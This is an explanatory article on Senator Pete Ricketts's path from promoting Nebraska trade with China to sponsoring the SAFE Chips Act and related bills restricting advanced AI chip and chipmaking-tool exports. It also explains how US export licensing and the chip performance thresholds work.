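# Senator Pete Ricketts on restricting advanced AI chip exports to China

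## Pete Ricketts's career and how US chip export controls work

Pete Ricketts is a Republican US senator from Nebraska who wants to stop American companies from selling China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. Data centers use thousands of these chips, which supply most of the processing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run AI models. In December 2025, Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to ship such chips to China.

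Ricketts joined the discount brokerage Ameritrade, later TD Ameritrade, in 1993, rose to chief operating officer, and left in 2006 to run for the Senate. He put more than $11 million of his own money into the race and lost to the Democrat Ben Nelson by 64% to 36%. Nebraskans elected him governor in 2014 and again in 2018, and he served from January 2015 to January 2023. A week after he left office, his successor, Jim Pillen, appointed him to the Senate seat that Ben Sasse had just resigned. The appointment drew criticism because Ricketts had helped fund Pillen's campaign, but Pillen denied that the money influenced his choice.

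In the 2024 special election for the rest of Sasse's term, Ricketts took 62.6% of the vote against the Democrat Preston Love Jr. His next race was much closer. The State of Nebraska's *Official Results, General Election November 3, 2026* (2026) give Ricketts 382,401 votes and Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader, 338,741, or 49.8% to 44.2%, a margin of 5.7 points. Hubbard (2026), in *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects*, attributes the close result to Nebraska's many nonpartisan voters, the unpopular war with Iran and high fuel prices. During the campaign, Osborn attacked AI data centers. Ricketts, who wants the computing power in America, defended building them as a matter of national security and said he favored developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

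### China in the governor's office and in the Senate

As governor, Ricketts sought more trade with China. On his first trade mission to Asia, in September 2015, he met officials from the ministries of Commerce, Agriculture and Foreign Affairs in Beijing, mainly to pursue beef sales. In *Growing Trade with Asia*, a column he wrote on his return, he called China's ban on beef imports one of the biggest hurdles to more trade. The following May, Farm Progress (2016) quoted him as saying that China's economy offered Nebraska's farmers and manufacturers "nearly boundless opportunities".

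Ricketts returned to China that November. The Associated Press' *Ricketts Touts Nebraska Businesses on China Trade Mission* (2016) reported that he visited a Nebraska pavilion at an agricultural fair that draws more than a million people. The delegation had 72 members, according to the Nebraska Department of Economic Development's *State of Nebraska Reinforces International Trade Ties with China* (2017), and Ricketts signed a sister-state agreement with the governor of Shaanxi province. He also broke ground there on a demonstration farm where Nebraska companies could show Chinese farmers their equipment. Six months later, in Omaha, he invited Chinese companies to invest. Speaking of Nebraska's irrigation machinery, he suggested that China "might take advantage of that technology", as Zhou and Zhang reported in *Nebraska serious about growing trade with China* (2017).

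Ricketts stated this outlook most fully in a January 2018 interview, *Nebraska's good relationship with China always has room to grow* (Zhang, 2018). He called a long-term relationship "crucial to the well-being of both of our countries" and said that any investment, domestic or international, was good for both Nebraska and China. He spoke well of the state university's Confucius Institute, a language and culture center set up with China's education ministry, and mentioned talking with companies such as the internet firm Tencent during Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting in Omaha. Both interviews ran in *China Daily*, a state-run Chinese newspaper that had reason to print his friendliest remarks. But Nebraska's development department republished the 2018 interview, and Ricketts's column about the first mission is similarly warm.

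Nebraska was exporting about $1.3 billion of goods a year to China, while the two Chinese investments Ricketts singled out totaled $28 million.

China was one subject among several in Ricketts's early Senate record. In March 2023 he questioned witnesses about China's trade with Latin America. *Ricketts Announces Subcommittee Assignments* (2023), released by his office that month, listed a seat on the Foreign Relations subcommittee that covers East Asia, but his statement in it focused on ethanol, federal regulation and the war in Ukraine. His emphasis had shifted by 2025, when he became that subcommittee's chairman. That spring he led a delegation to Taiwan and the Philippines with Coons and the Republican Ted Budd, and met Taiwan's president. Senator Pete Ricketts's office (2025) described him and Coons as working together to support allies "against Communist China's aggression". In May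 the subcommittee ran a tabletop exercise, a crisis simulation held in a meeting room, on the defense of Taiwan. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases (2025), Ricketts warned there that Xi Jinping had signaled his military to be ready to seize the island by 2027.

How far this amounts to a reversal depends on which parts of his record one compares. Beef and popcorn have no military use, so a senator can support selling farm goods to China while opposing chip sales. His role has also changed, from promoting a farm state's exports to chairing a subcommittee on East Asia, where he focuses on Taiwan. But as governor he also welcomed Chinese investment of any kind and joint university research, which he seems unlikely to do now. The people he called "our friends in China" in 2018 were beef buyers, not the Communist Party, though the ministries he met in Beijing belonged to the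 same government he now describes as an aggressor.

### Two committees

Ricketts's seats give him two kinds of influence over chip exports. He chairs the subcommittee that deals with US relations with East Asia and the Pacific. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Subcommittees* page lists non-proliferation and the promotion of American exports among the subcommittee's responsibilities, and lists Coons as its ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. As chairman, Ricketts can call hearings and choose their subject. He and Coons, his Democratic co-sponsor, already worked together on the subcommittee.

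The Senate's Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs oversees export controls, rather than a foreign policy or defense committee. Senator Pete Ricketts's office listed "export promotion and controls" among the committee's duties, along with deposit insurance and public housing, in *Ricketts Announces Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* (2025). When Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), the Senate referred it to this committee. He sits on the committee and its subcommittee for national security and international trade but chairs neither, so he can argue for his bill and vote on it but does not set the agenda.

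### Licenses and the officials who grant them

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed it as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, and President Trump signed it on August 13, 2018. The Act lets the executive branch regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. It also authorizes a list of controlled items and a ban on shipping them without permission when the rules require it.

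That permission is an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the list, receives the applications and enforces the rules. An exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. BIS then decides with other agencies, chiefly the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

A license requirement therefore still allows exports that officials approve, and how strict it is depends on the license review policy, the standard they apply to applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a license unless the exporter overcomes that presumption. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each sale without a presumption either way. BIS can partly open a nearly closed market by changing only the review policy, while the chip stays on the list and still requires a license.

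### What the control list measures

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Entry 3A090 uses numerical thresholds rather than product names, so a chip that reaches the thresholds needs a license regardless of who made it.

The main number is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it this way:

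TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist mostly of this arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their datasheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Many chips can work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but multiplying by the bit length makes their scores about the same for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

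The second number is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable area in square millimeters

The applicable area is, roughly, the area of the chip's logic circuits that use modern, non-planar transistors.

Take an invented chip that performs 75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 75 × 16 = 2,400. If its circuits cover 400 square millimeters, its performance density is 2,400 ÷ 400 = 6. The thresholds that BIS published in February 2025 were these:

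| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The invented chip has half the speed of the 4,800 line, but its density of 6 puts it in 3A090.a, the stricter category. If the same circuits were spread over 800 square millimeters, the density would drop to 3 and the chip would move to 3A090.b. At 2,000 square millimeters, the density would be 1.2 and neither part would apply. The density test exists because a limit on speed alone would encourage manufacturers to sell the same compute in smaller pieces. A buyer could put two of the original chips side by side and have a TPP of 4,800 on 800 square millimeters of silicon.

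Exports to China under either part of the entry require a license. In the February 2025 text, the requirement for 3A090.a covered every destination, while the one for 3A090.b covered a narrower set of countries. Chips with a TPP below 4,800, including many gaming graphics cards, are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers.

Manufacturers could misreport these figures, so BIS also requires foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. A foundry can overcome this presumption with figures from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized or, under certain conditions, with a count showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

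Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, in gigabytes per second. The SAFE Chips Act and recent BIS rules call it DRAM bandwidth, after the type of memory involved. A processor has to wait for data to arrive from memory before it can do arithmetic on it. Suppose a chip has to read all of a 100-gigabyte model to produce each word of an answer. With a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, each word takes at least a fortieth of a second, regardless of the chip's TPP. A chip with modest TPP and fast memory can therefore be good for running a model even if it is a poor choice for training one.

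### Changing the rules without Congress

BIS can change all of these numbers itself. In October 2023 it tightened the controls it had introduced a year earlier. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) shows that BIS replaced the first paragraph of 3A090 with simpler, broader ones. BIS can also act very quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these rules from the usual requirement that an agency publish a proposal and hear objections first. The February 2025 correction to 3A090 took effect on February 11, three days before it was published, and BIS invited comments afterward.

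The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use the same power to loosen controls. On January 15, 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. President Trump had announced the month before that the H200 could be sold to approved Chinese buyers. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which 3A090.a begins. Exporters have to meet conditions on American supply, customer screening and independent testing, and officials can still deny a license. The rule took effect the day it was published, with no vote in Congress and no prior comment period. BIS expected it to bring about 100 more license applications a year,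 reasoning that companies are more likely to apply without a presumption of denial.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this discretion with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Chips get faster every year, so a threshold that marks the frontier when Congress writes it may describe ordinary equipment a few years later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, made this argument when the bureau announced the January rule. He said controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that supervised H200 sales would strengthen American technology. BIS used its discretion to tighten controls in 2023 and to loosen them in 2026, and a law that removed it could make the government somewhat slower to do either.

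Ricketts's bill would add a section to the 2018 Act covering advanced AI chips bound for China. The Secretary of Commerce would still have to require a license to export them, but would also have to deny every application.

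## Ricketts's case for keeping advanced chips from China

Ricketts gave his reasons for refusing every license when he introduced the bill on December 4, 2025, and nearly all of them appear in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). He argues that AI "will drive the next industrial and military revolution" and that the United States is in a "zero-sum competition" with China to lead it. In his view, compute largely decides who leads. American companies make the best AI chips, while China depends on foreign chips because its own are not good enough or plentiful enough to compete. He concludes that refusing to sell American chips to China protects the American lead, which he expects to widen "exponentially".

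The evidence about Chinese chipmaking is strong, but it is less certain that compute decides the contest. "Zero-sum" is the weakest part of the argument as Ricketts words it.

Ricketts offers modest evidence for the forecast that AI will bring an industrial revolution. At a Washington technology fair in June 2025, he said that businesses become 14% more productive within months of adopting AI. *Ricketts at AI+ Expo*, published by his Senate office, gives no source for the figure. For the military side of the case, his office points to Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Under that policy, a chip sold to a Chinese company may also be used by the army.

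David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave the Banking Committee examples from recent wars. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders, and Ukraine's launch of drones from deep inside Russia against strategic aircraft. Both operations were highly precise, but Feith did not say how much of that precision came from AI.

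### The December 2025 hearing

Ricketts had made the same case two days before he introduced the bill, at a hearing of his East Asia subcommittee on December 2. In his opening statement, which the news site MeriTalk reported, he compared the AI plans that Washington and Beijing had published that summer. He said that American leadership "benefits the free world", while China would reshape the global system around "authoritarian values". He also said that American companies make the best chips and that "denying Beijing access to these chips is therefore essential". Coons cited figures that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Congress, which showed that China can make 200,000 advanced AI chips a year and the United States and its allies more than 10 million.

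The committee's page for the hearing, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), lists no witness from a chipmaker. The three witnesses who discussed compute in most detail all supported controls, though they differed on how important compute is.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department, called compute "almost certainly the largest single advantage" the United States has over China. He thought that without the Biden administration's ban on chip exports, China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He quoted Chinese executives in support. Wang Qi, a vice president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the company's most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng, who runs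 the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never held the company back, but the bans on advanced chips did. These statements deserve some weight because executives who want Washington to lift the controls have little reason to advertise that they work, although a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a company that has fallen behind.

In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chris Miller (2025), a professor at Tufts University, named three inputs to AI leadership: computing power, electrical power and "brain power", meaning skilled people. He judged that the United States had a substantial lead in computing power, that China led in electrical power, and that the American lead in skilled people was shrinking fast. The shrinking lead in talent worried him as much as any leak of chips. In 2023, 47% of the world's leading AI researchers came from China but only 28%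 worked there, and since then China has kept more of them at home.

Tarun Chhabra is head of national security policy at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra conceded that China has far more spare electricity and a deep pool of engineers. Washington can do little about either, but it can decide where American chips go. This case for denial holds even if compute is only one input among several, so it is stronger than Ricketts's version.

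Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so a rule that left them short of compute would help its business. It also lost some customers when, in September 2025, it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate.

### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

The estimates differ in what they count, but all of them put China far behind.

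| Estimate | China's output | Quality of the best chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, quoted by Coons in MeriTalk | 200,000 chips a year, against more than 10 million | not given |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | roughly a hundredth of the number of US-designed chips | US chips about 4 times as capable |
| Miller, December 2025 | under 5% of Western capacity for the most advanced chips in 2026 and 2027 | not given |
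| Feith, June 2026 | Huawei: 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, against 6.89 million for the US | Nvidia's 5 to 8 times as powerful as Huawei's, perhaps 17 times by 2027 |

A B300-equivalent is the compute supplied by one B300, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so the measure reflects both the number of chips and their quality. By this measure, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces between 0.9% and 2.3% of the American total. Feith added that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei's difficulty is greater than even the foreign controls on finished chips suggest, because Miller found that its recent products relied on Korean memory and on processors made in Taiwan.

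These figures are not fully independent. Miller and Feith both drew on one analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, while Chhabra and Coons relied on testimony by Commerce Department officials. The figure for 2026 is also a projection, and everyone who cited these numbers at the hearings favored controls. But the gap would remain large even if the estimates were well off. If Huawei made ten times as much as the higher estimate, it would still produce less than a quarter of the American total.

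Besides domestically made chips, Chinese companies use chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, and data centers abroad. China's production figures therefore show roughly how much compute it would have if efforts to deny it foreign compute succeeded completely, which they have not.

Allen told the subcommittee that the most important American export controls are those on advanced chipmaking machines, and Miller saw "real gaps" in those controls. In Allen's view, China's chip designers are good but its factories lack the best equipment, and SMIC, its most advanced producer of logic chips, has been stuck for years at a generation of manufacturing that Taiwan's TSMC had reached by 2018. Ricketts's later MATCH Act deals with advanced chipmaking machines.

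### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than the two countries' chip production would suggest. Miller told the hearing that Chinese engineers can build models "almost as good" as American ones, and Chhabra described Chinese labs as "right on our heels". In late 2026, the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the best American ones.

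Foreign chips explain part of this, and distillation explains another part. In distillation, a developer sends an American model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less compute than the original research did. Chhabra and Feith both accuse Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. If they are right, some of the quality of Chinese models comes indirectly from American compute. Chinese researchers have also learned to get better results from less compute. Neither witness estimated how much each of these contributes. That matters for Ricketts's case because distillation would help China follow closely but not lead, while better methods could help it do both.

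Compute also has benefits that don't show up in a comparison of the best models. Feith mentioned that it lets a lab run more experiments and use a model on a larger scale. Two countries with equally good models would be in very different positions if one could run fifty times as many copies.

Miller considered whether better software would make compute less important, and answered that technology companies in both countries keep spending heavily on compute. Allen expected five American companies alone to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026. This spending shows that the companies believe compute still matters, which is decent evidence but not proof. Chips also need power, and Miller said the United States already cannot make full use of its compute because it struggles to find enough electricity for data centers. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over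 ten times the American increase by Chhabra's figures. The evidence suggests that compute is China's main shortage and the one the United States can do most to prolong, but it doesn't show that compute decides who leads.

### Is the contest zero-sum?

In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss. Trade is usually not zero-sum, and as governor, Ricketts described commerce with China as good for both countries. Much of what AI can do is not zero-sum either. For example, a drug that a Chinese laboratory discovers with AI could treat patients in Omaha.

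Miller supports controls, but his view of the technology strengthens the objection. He doubts that there is an "AGI threshold", a sudden leap after which one country is decisively ahead, and expects AI to change economies through many uses over many years. If so, the race would have no end point and both countries could become much richer. It would then be more useful to ask how well each country uses AI than which one wins.

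The best reply is that Ricketts's office wrote of a zero-sum competition for "global AI leadership", which two countries cannot both hold. Military strength is also relative, since a weapon that makes one army more effective leaves its opponent less safe. Chhabra also argued that the Communist Party does not want coexistence or a division of labor with the United States. He cited "dual circulation", a strategy for making China independent of foreign suppliers while keeping other countries dependent on Chinese ones. If China means to replace its American suppliers as soon as it can, their gains from the trade will be temporary.

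This answers the objection for military power and control of supply chains, but it does not make medicine or farming zero-sum. Ricketts could drop the phrase without weakening his case much, because to justify refusing a sale he only needs to show that the strategic harm outweighs the benefits. That can be true even if both countries gain from AI in other ways.

### Selling American AI to everyone else

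Ricketts wants American AI to spread quickly through the rest of the world. He argues that countries are choosing data center suppliers now and that those choices will shape the market for decades. He wants them to adopt the whole American "stack", from the chips to the models and applications that run on them.

That brought him into conflict with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to MeriTalk, the 18 allies in the first tier were largely exempt, the about 120 countries in the second faced caps on the chips they could buy, and the countries of concern in the third, such as China, could buy none.

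Ricketts and six other Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on April 11, 2025, urging him to withdraw the rule before companies had to comply with it on May 15. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025) has the full text. The senators objected that the caps were arbitrary and that the rule put Israel in the second tier, and they warned that buyers who reached their limit would turn to "Communist China's unregulated, cheap substitutes". Their claim that only the 18 first-tier countries would have access to American technology was overstated, since by their own account second-tier countries could still buy within limits.

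The warning about Chinese substitutes also fits poorly with Ricketts's later claim that China cannot make enough good chips for itself, since a country with few chips to spare is not much of a rival supplier. The senators' fear is more plausible for the 2030s than for 2025. In December 2025, Miller saw "little evidence" that other countries were switching to Chinese chips, but thought China might sell them abroad below market prices if its factories ever caught up.

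The administration announced on May 7 that it would rescind the rule, and Ricketts welcomed the decision. In July he wrote to Lutnick again, this time with four Republican colleagues, to ask for a replacement. In the letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Colleagues Call for a Stable Regulatory Environment*, they rejected any return to "tiers and caps". For technology designed to train the most advanced models, they proposed security controls and "know-your-customer" checks, which require a seller to establish who a buyer is. Other American technology would "flow freely". They described limiting China and helping American companies compete abroad as "both prongs" of one policy.

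Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, agreed that the old rule was too complicated but wanted a stricter replacement. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she called for "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities" and for keeping the center of AI infrastructure in the United States.

Ricketts's position is consistent in principle, since a government can refuse to sell chips to China and still sell them to other countries. But Chinese companies might gain access to any chip sold to a third country, and without caps on those sales, preventing this depends almost entirely on customer checks.

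Events after May 2025 show how this can fail. Since 2022, American rules had restricted sales to Chinese companies both in China and abroad. According to Feith, the Biden administration made those restrictions part of the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration then stopped enforcing the rule without formally replacing it. That apparently left Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore free to buy servers with Blackwell chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a license. Ricketts had asked for an alternative in both letters, so the administration was responsible for the lack of one. But he and his colleagues had also pressed the administration to withdraw the rule within five weeks, which left little time to write an alternative.

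Customer checks can catch a subsidiary that buys under its own name. They are less useful when a Chinese company rents compute from a foreign data center, because the data center keeps the chips and the seller may never learn who is using them. The July proposal could also miss the fast-memory chips that are better suited to running models, because it would apply the checks to technology designed for training.

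### Where Ricketts sees the danger

Ricketts sees the main danger of AI as China leading in it. "A world where Communist China is dominant in AI is very bad", he told a Senate hearing with Secretary of State Marco Rubio (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race*, 2026). On Fox Business the same week, he applied this to domestic policy, saying "If we do things that hamper that innovation, we're going to lose" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China*, 2026). He did not say which rules he had in mind.

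Ricketts has supported regulation of some narrower harms. In September 2023 he introduced a bill to require digital watermarks on AI-generated material, including political advertising. Deepfakes "can ruin lives, impact markets, and even influence elections", he said in his office's *Ricketts Introduces Bill to Combat Deepfakes, Require Watermarks on A.I.-Generated Content* (2023). Four federal agencies would have written the guidelines, and AI companies would have had a year to comply. In the Regulating AI podcast's *Balancing AI Advancements With Public Safety and Transparency with Senator Pete Ricketts*, he also discussed the case for a federal law that overrides state AI rules.

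By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed bank regulators because it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. That month, Ricketts asked Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, how the Fed would prepare for what such models could do "if used in the wrong hands", as reported in FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). Ricketts does not appear to have spoken publicly about superintelligence or AI systems escaping human control.

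Ricketts's most recent domestic AI dispute was over electricity bills. He backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have utility regulators consider charging large data centers for the power plants and lines they require. Adcox (2026) reported in *Ricketts Expects Data Center Ratepayer Bill to Return After Election* that the bill won 57 Senate votes that September, three short of the number needed to advance. Ricketts said that towns should agree on power and water terms with developers before letting them build.

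## What the SAFE Chips Act and Ricketts's later bills would do

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Secretary of Commerce to demand a license for shipping an advanced AI chip to a "foreign adversary country", and then to "deny any application for such a license". Requiring a license that officials must refuse builds on the existing system, which already penalizes shipping without one. The bill contains no waiver, so the Secretary could not make an exception for a particular buyer.

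The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill covers any buyer located in one of them, including an American company with a data center in Shanghai. It also covers buyers elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in one of the four countries, so a Chinese company could not get around the ban by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. This rule depends on headquarters rather than share ownership, so a company with Chinese investors and a Singapore headquarters could still buy chips if other rules allowed it.

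The bill exempts chips, however powerful, that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts such chips only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. A gaming card at or above that threshold would still need a license under BIS's rules, but officials could grant it.

The bill's largest gap is that it does not cover renting compute from foreign data centers, because it controls only the export, reexport and transfer of the chips themselves. It also has no provisions against smuggling and does not cancel licenses that BIS has already issued.

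### The H20, the H200 and the MI308

The bill counts a chip as "advanced" if it falls under control list entry 3A090 or 4A090, is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a chip that does, or meets any of six numerical tests. Three tests use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, the control list's measures of speed and of speed per unit of chip area. The other three use memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

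The sponsors fitted these numbers closely to existing products, as Nvidia's H20 and H200 show. According to published specifications, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H200 about 989 trillion. Those figures already include the TPP formula's factor of 2, so multiplying them by 16 gives TPPs of 2,368 and about 15,800. Both chips measure about 814 square millimeters, so their performance densities are 2.9 and 19.4.

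| Test in the SAFE Chips Act | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368: below | 15,800: above |
| TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | TPP 2,368: below | above |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | density 2.9: below | above |
| Memory bandwidth of 4,100 GB/s or more | 4,000: below | 4,800: above |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | 900: below | 900: below |
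| Memory plus interconnect of 5,000 GB/s or more | 4,900: below | 5,700: above |

The H20 falls below all six limits, three of them by less than 3%. The H200 exceeds five, and exceeding one would be enough to ban it. The H20 could still be caught by the "substantially similar" clause, which has no numerical limits. It is a slowed-down version of chips that 3A090 plainly covers, and a strict official could argue that it is similar enough. That reading would leave the carefully chosen memory limit with little purpose, so the sponsors probably did not intend it.

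It is less clear whether AMD's competing chip, the MI308, stays within the thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* listed it beside the H20 as a chip that does. But AMD derived the MI308 from its MI300X, which has a memory bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second. If AMD slowed the arithmetic and left the memory alone, the MI308 would exceed two of the bandwidth limits regardless of its TPP. The bill only removes the government's power to approve chips above the thresholds. BIS could still require licenses for chips below them, so Tom's Hardware's claim that those chips could go to China without a license doesn't follow.

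Ricketts's office presented the bill as codifying the Trump administration's limits, and defined the banned chips as those "more powerful than those currently licensed for export". This was accurate for speed and density in December 2025, when the bill's three thresholds together covered the same chips as 3A090. But the bill also set memory thresholds, which that entry lacked. If the MI308 exceeds them, the bill would have banned a chip that the government had agreed to license that year. The bill would also have replaced a presumption of denial with mandatory denial.

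The description became outdated four days later, when Trump approved H200 sales. Passing the SAFE Chips Act now would overturn the administration's policy.

### What happens after 30 months

The Jerusalem Post reported that the bill would stop the administration from loosening the rules "for two and a half years". After those 30 months, Commerce could alter the technical thresholds. The duty to refuse licenses has no end date, so the ban would continue indefinitely if Commerce left the thresholds alone.

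To change the thresholds, the Secretary would need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from several departments that decides which foreign companies go on trade blacklists. The Secretary would also have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee at least 30 days before publishing the change. The briefing would have to cover how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies and China's military and cyber capabilities, and whether the United States would keep its advantage in compute. Neither congressional committee could veto the change, so a determined administration could raise the thresholds until they covered almost no chips.

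For the first 30 months, BIS could apparently tighten the rules but not loosen them. The bill's ban covers whatever 3A090 covers, so it would extend to any slower chips BIS added to that entry. Chips that BIS removed from the entry would still be banned under the bill's own thresholds. If the bill became law in December 2026, those thresholds would stay in place until June 2029, five months after Trump's term ends.

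### Sponsors and objections

Ricketts and Coons had four original cosponsors, the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim, so the bill began with three senators from each party. The U.S. Senate record listed no activity on the bill between its referral to the Banking Committee and June 2026.

Kessler's argument that controls should change with technology applies to a 30-month freeze, since by 2029 a chip at the level of the H20 will be far behind the best. The sponsors intend this, because a fixed limit widens the gap in compute as American chips improve. Their reasoning holds as long as China cannot make comparable chips in large numbers. If it learns to, the ban would mostly shift sales from Nvidia to Huawei, and officials could not respond until the 30 months ended.

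The lack of a waiver is harder to defend, because a president could not approve a sale to an American company's own data center in China or offer chips in return for a concession that Washington wanted more. The sponsors can reply that security controls should not be traded for concessions, and that BIS's overnight change in January 2026 showed how little protection a flexible rule gives. A narrow waiver, with notice to Congress, would answer most of the objection without reopening the market.

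### The MATCH Act

Ricketts's MATCH Act (S. 4281), introduced in April 2026, is meant to keep China from buying the machines it would need to make its own advanced chips. It focuses on a list of Chinese chipmakers and on "chokepoint" tools, the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make itself and only a few foreign companies supply.

American rules alone cannot close this market, because some of the most important suppliers are foreign. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on the foreign machines.

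Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that negotiators had since softened the servicing rules. ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned from doing so. This is a large concession, because these machines need regular maintenance and a service ban could gradually disable equipment that Chinese factories already own.

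Toolmakers have a commercial objection, since ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its revenue this year. They can also argue that lost sales mean less money for research, and that Chinese factories gain a reason to buy from local toolmakers. For the Dutch and Japanese governments, the problem is sovereignty, because they would have five months to change their own trade policy before Washington regulated their companies for them. Beijing also objected, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covered its response to the MATCH Act and two related bills in July.

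The case for the deadline is that partial controls are the worst arrangement for American toolmakers, which lose Chinese customers to foreign rivals while China still gets the machines. But the threat works only if allies give in or American controls can stop the rivals' sales. An ally that resented the pressure might cooperate less on enforcement, which the policy also needs.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

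The chip bill that has advanced furthest is the AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456, which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced on April 30, 2026, with Elizabeth Warren as co-lead. FDD Action (2026) lists Ricketts among the bill's four other original cosponsors.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* divides chips into two groups. Officials would have to refuse every license for "restricted" chips, which have either a TPP of at least 21,000 or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4, falls just outside this group. Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 would be restricted at the much lower TPP and density thresholds of the SAFE Chips Act.

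It would instead be a "covered" chip, and so would the H20, because the bill's memory bandwidth threshold is 1,400 gigabytes per second, not 4,100. The bill would cancel existing licenses for covered chips and require officials to deny new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely control how long the pause lasted.

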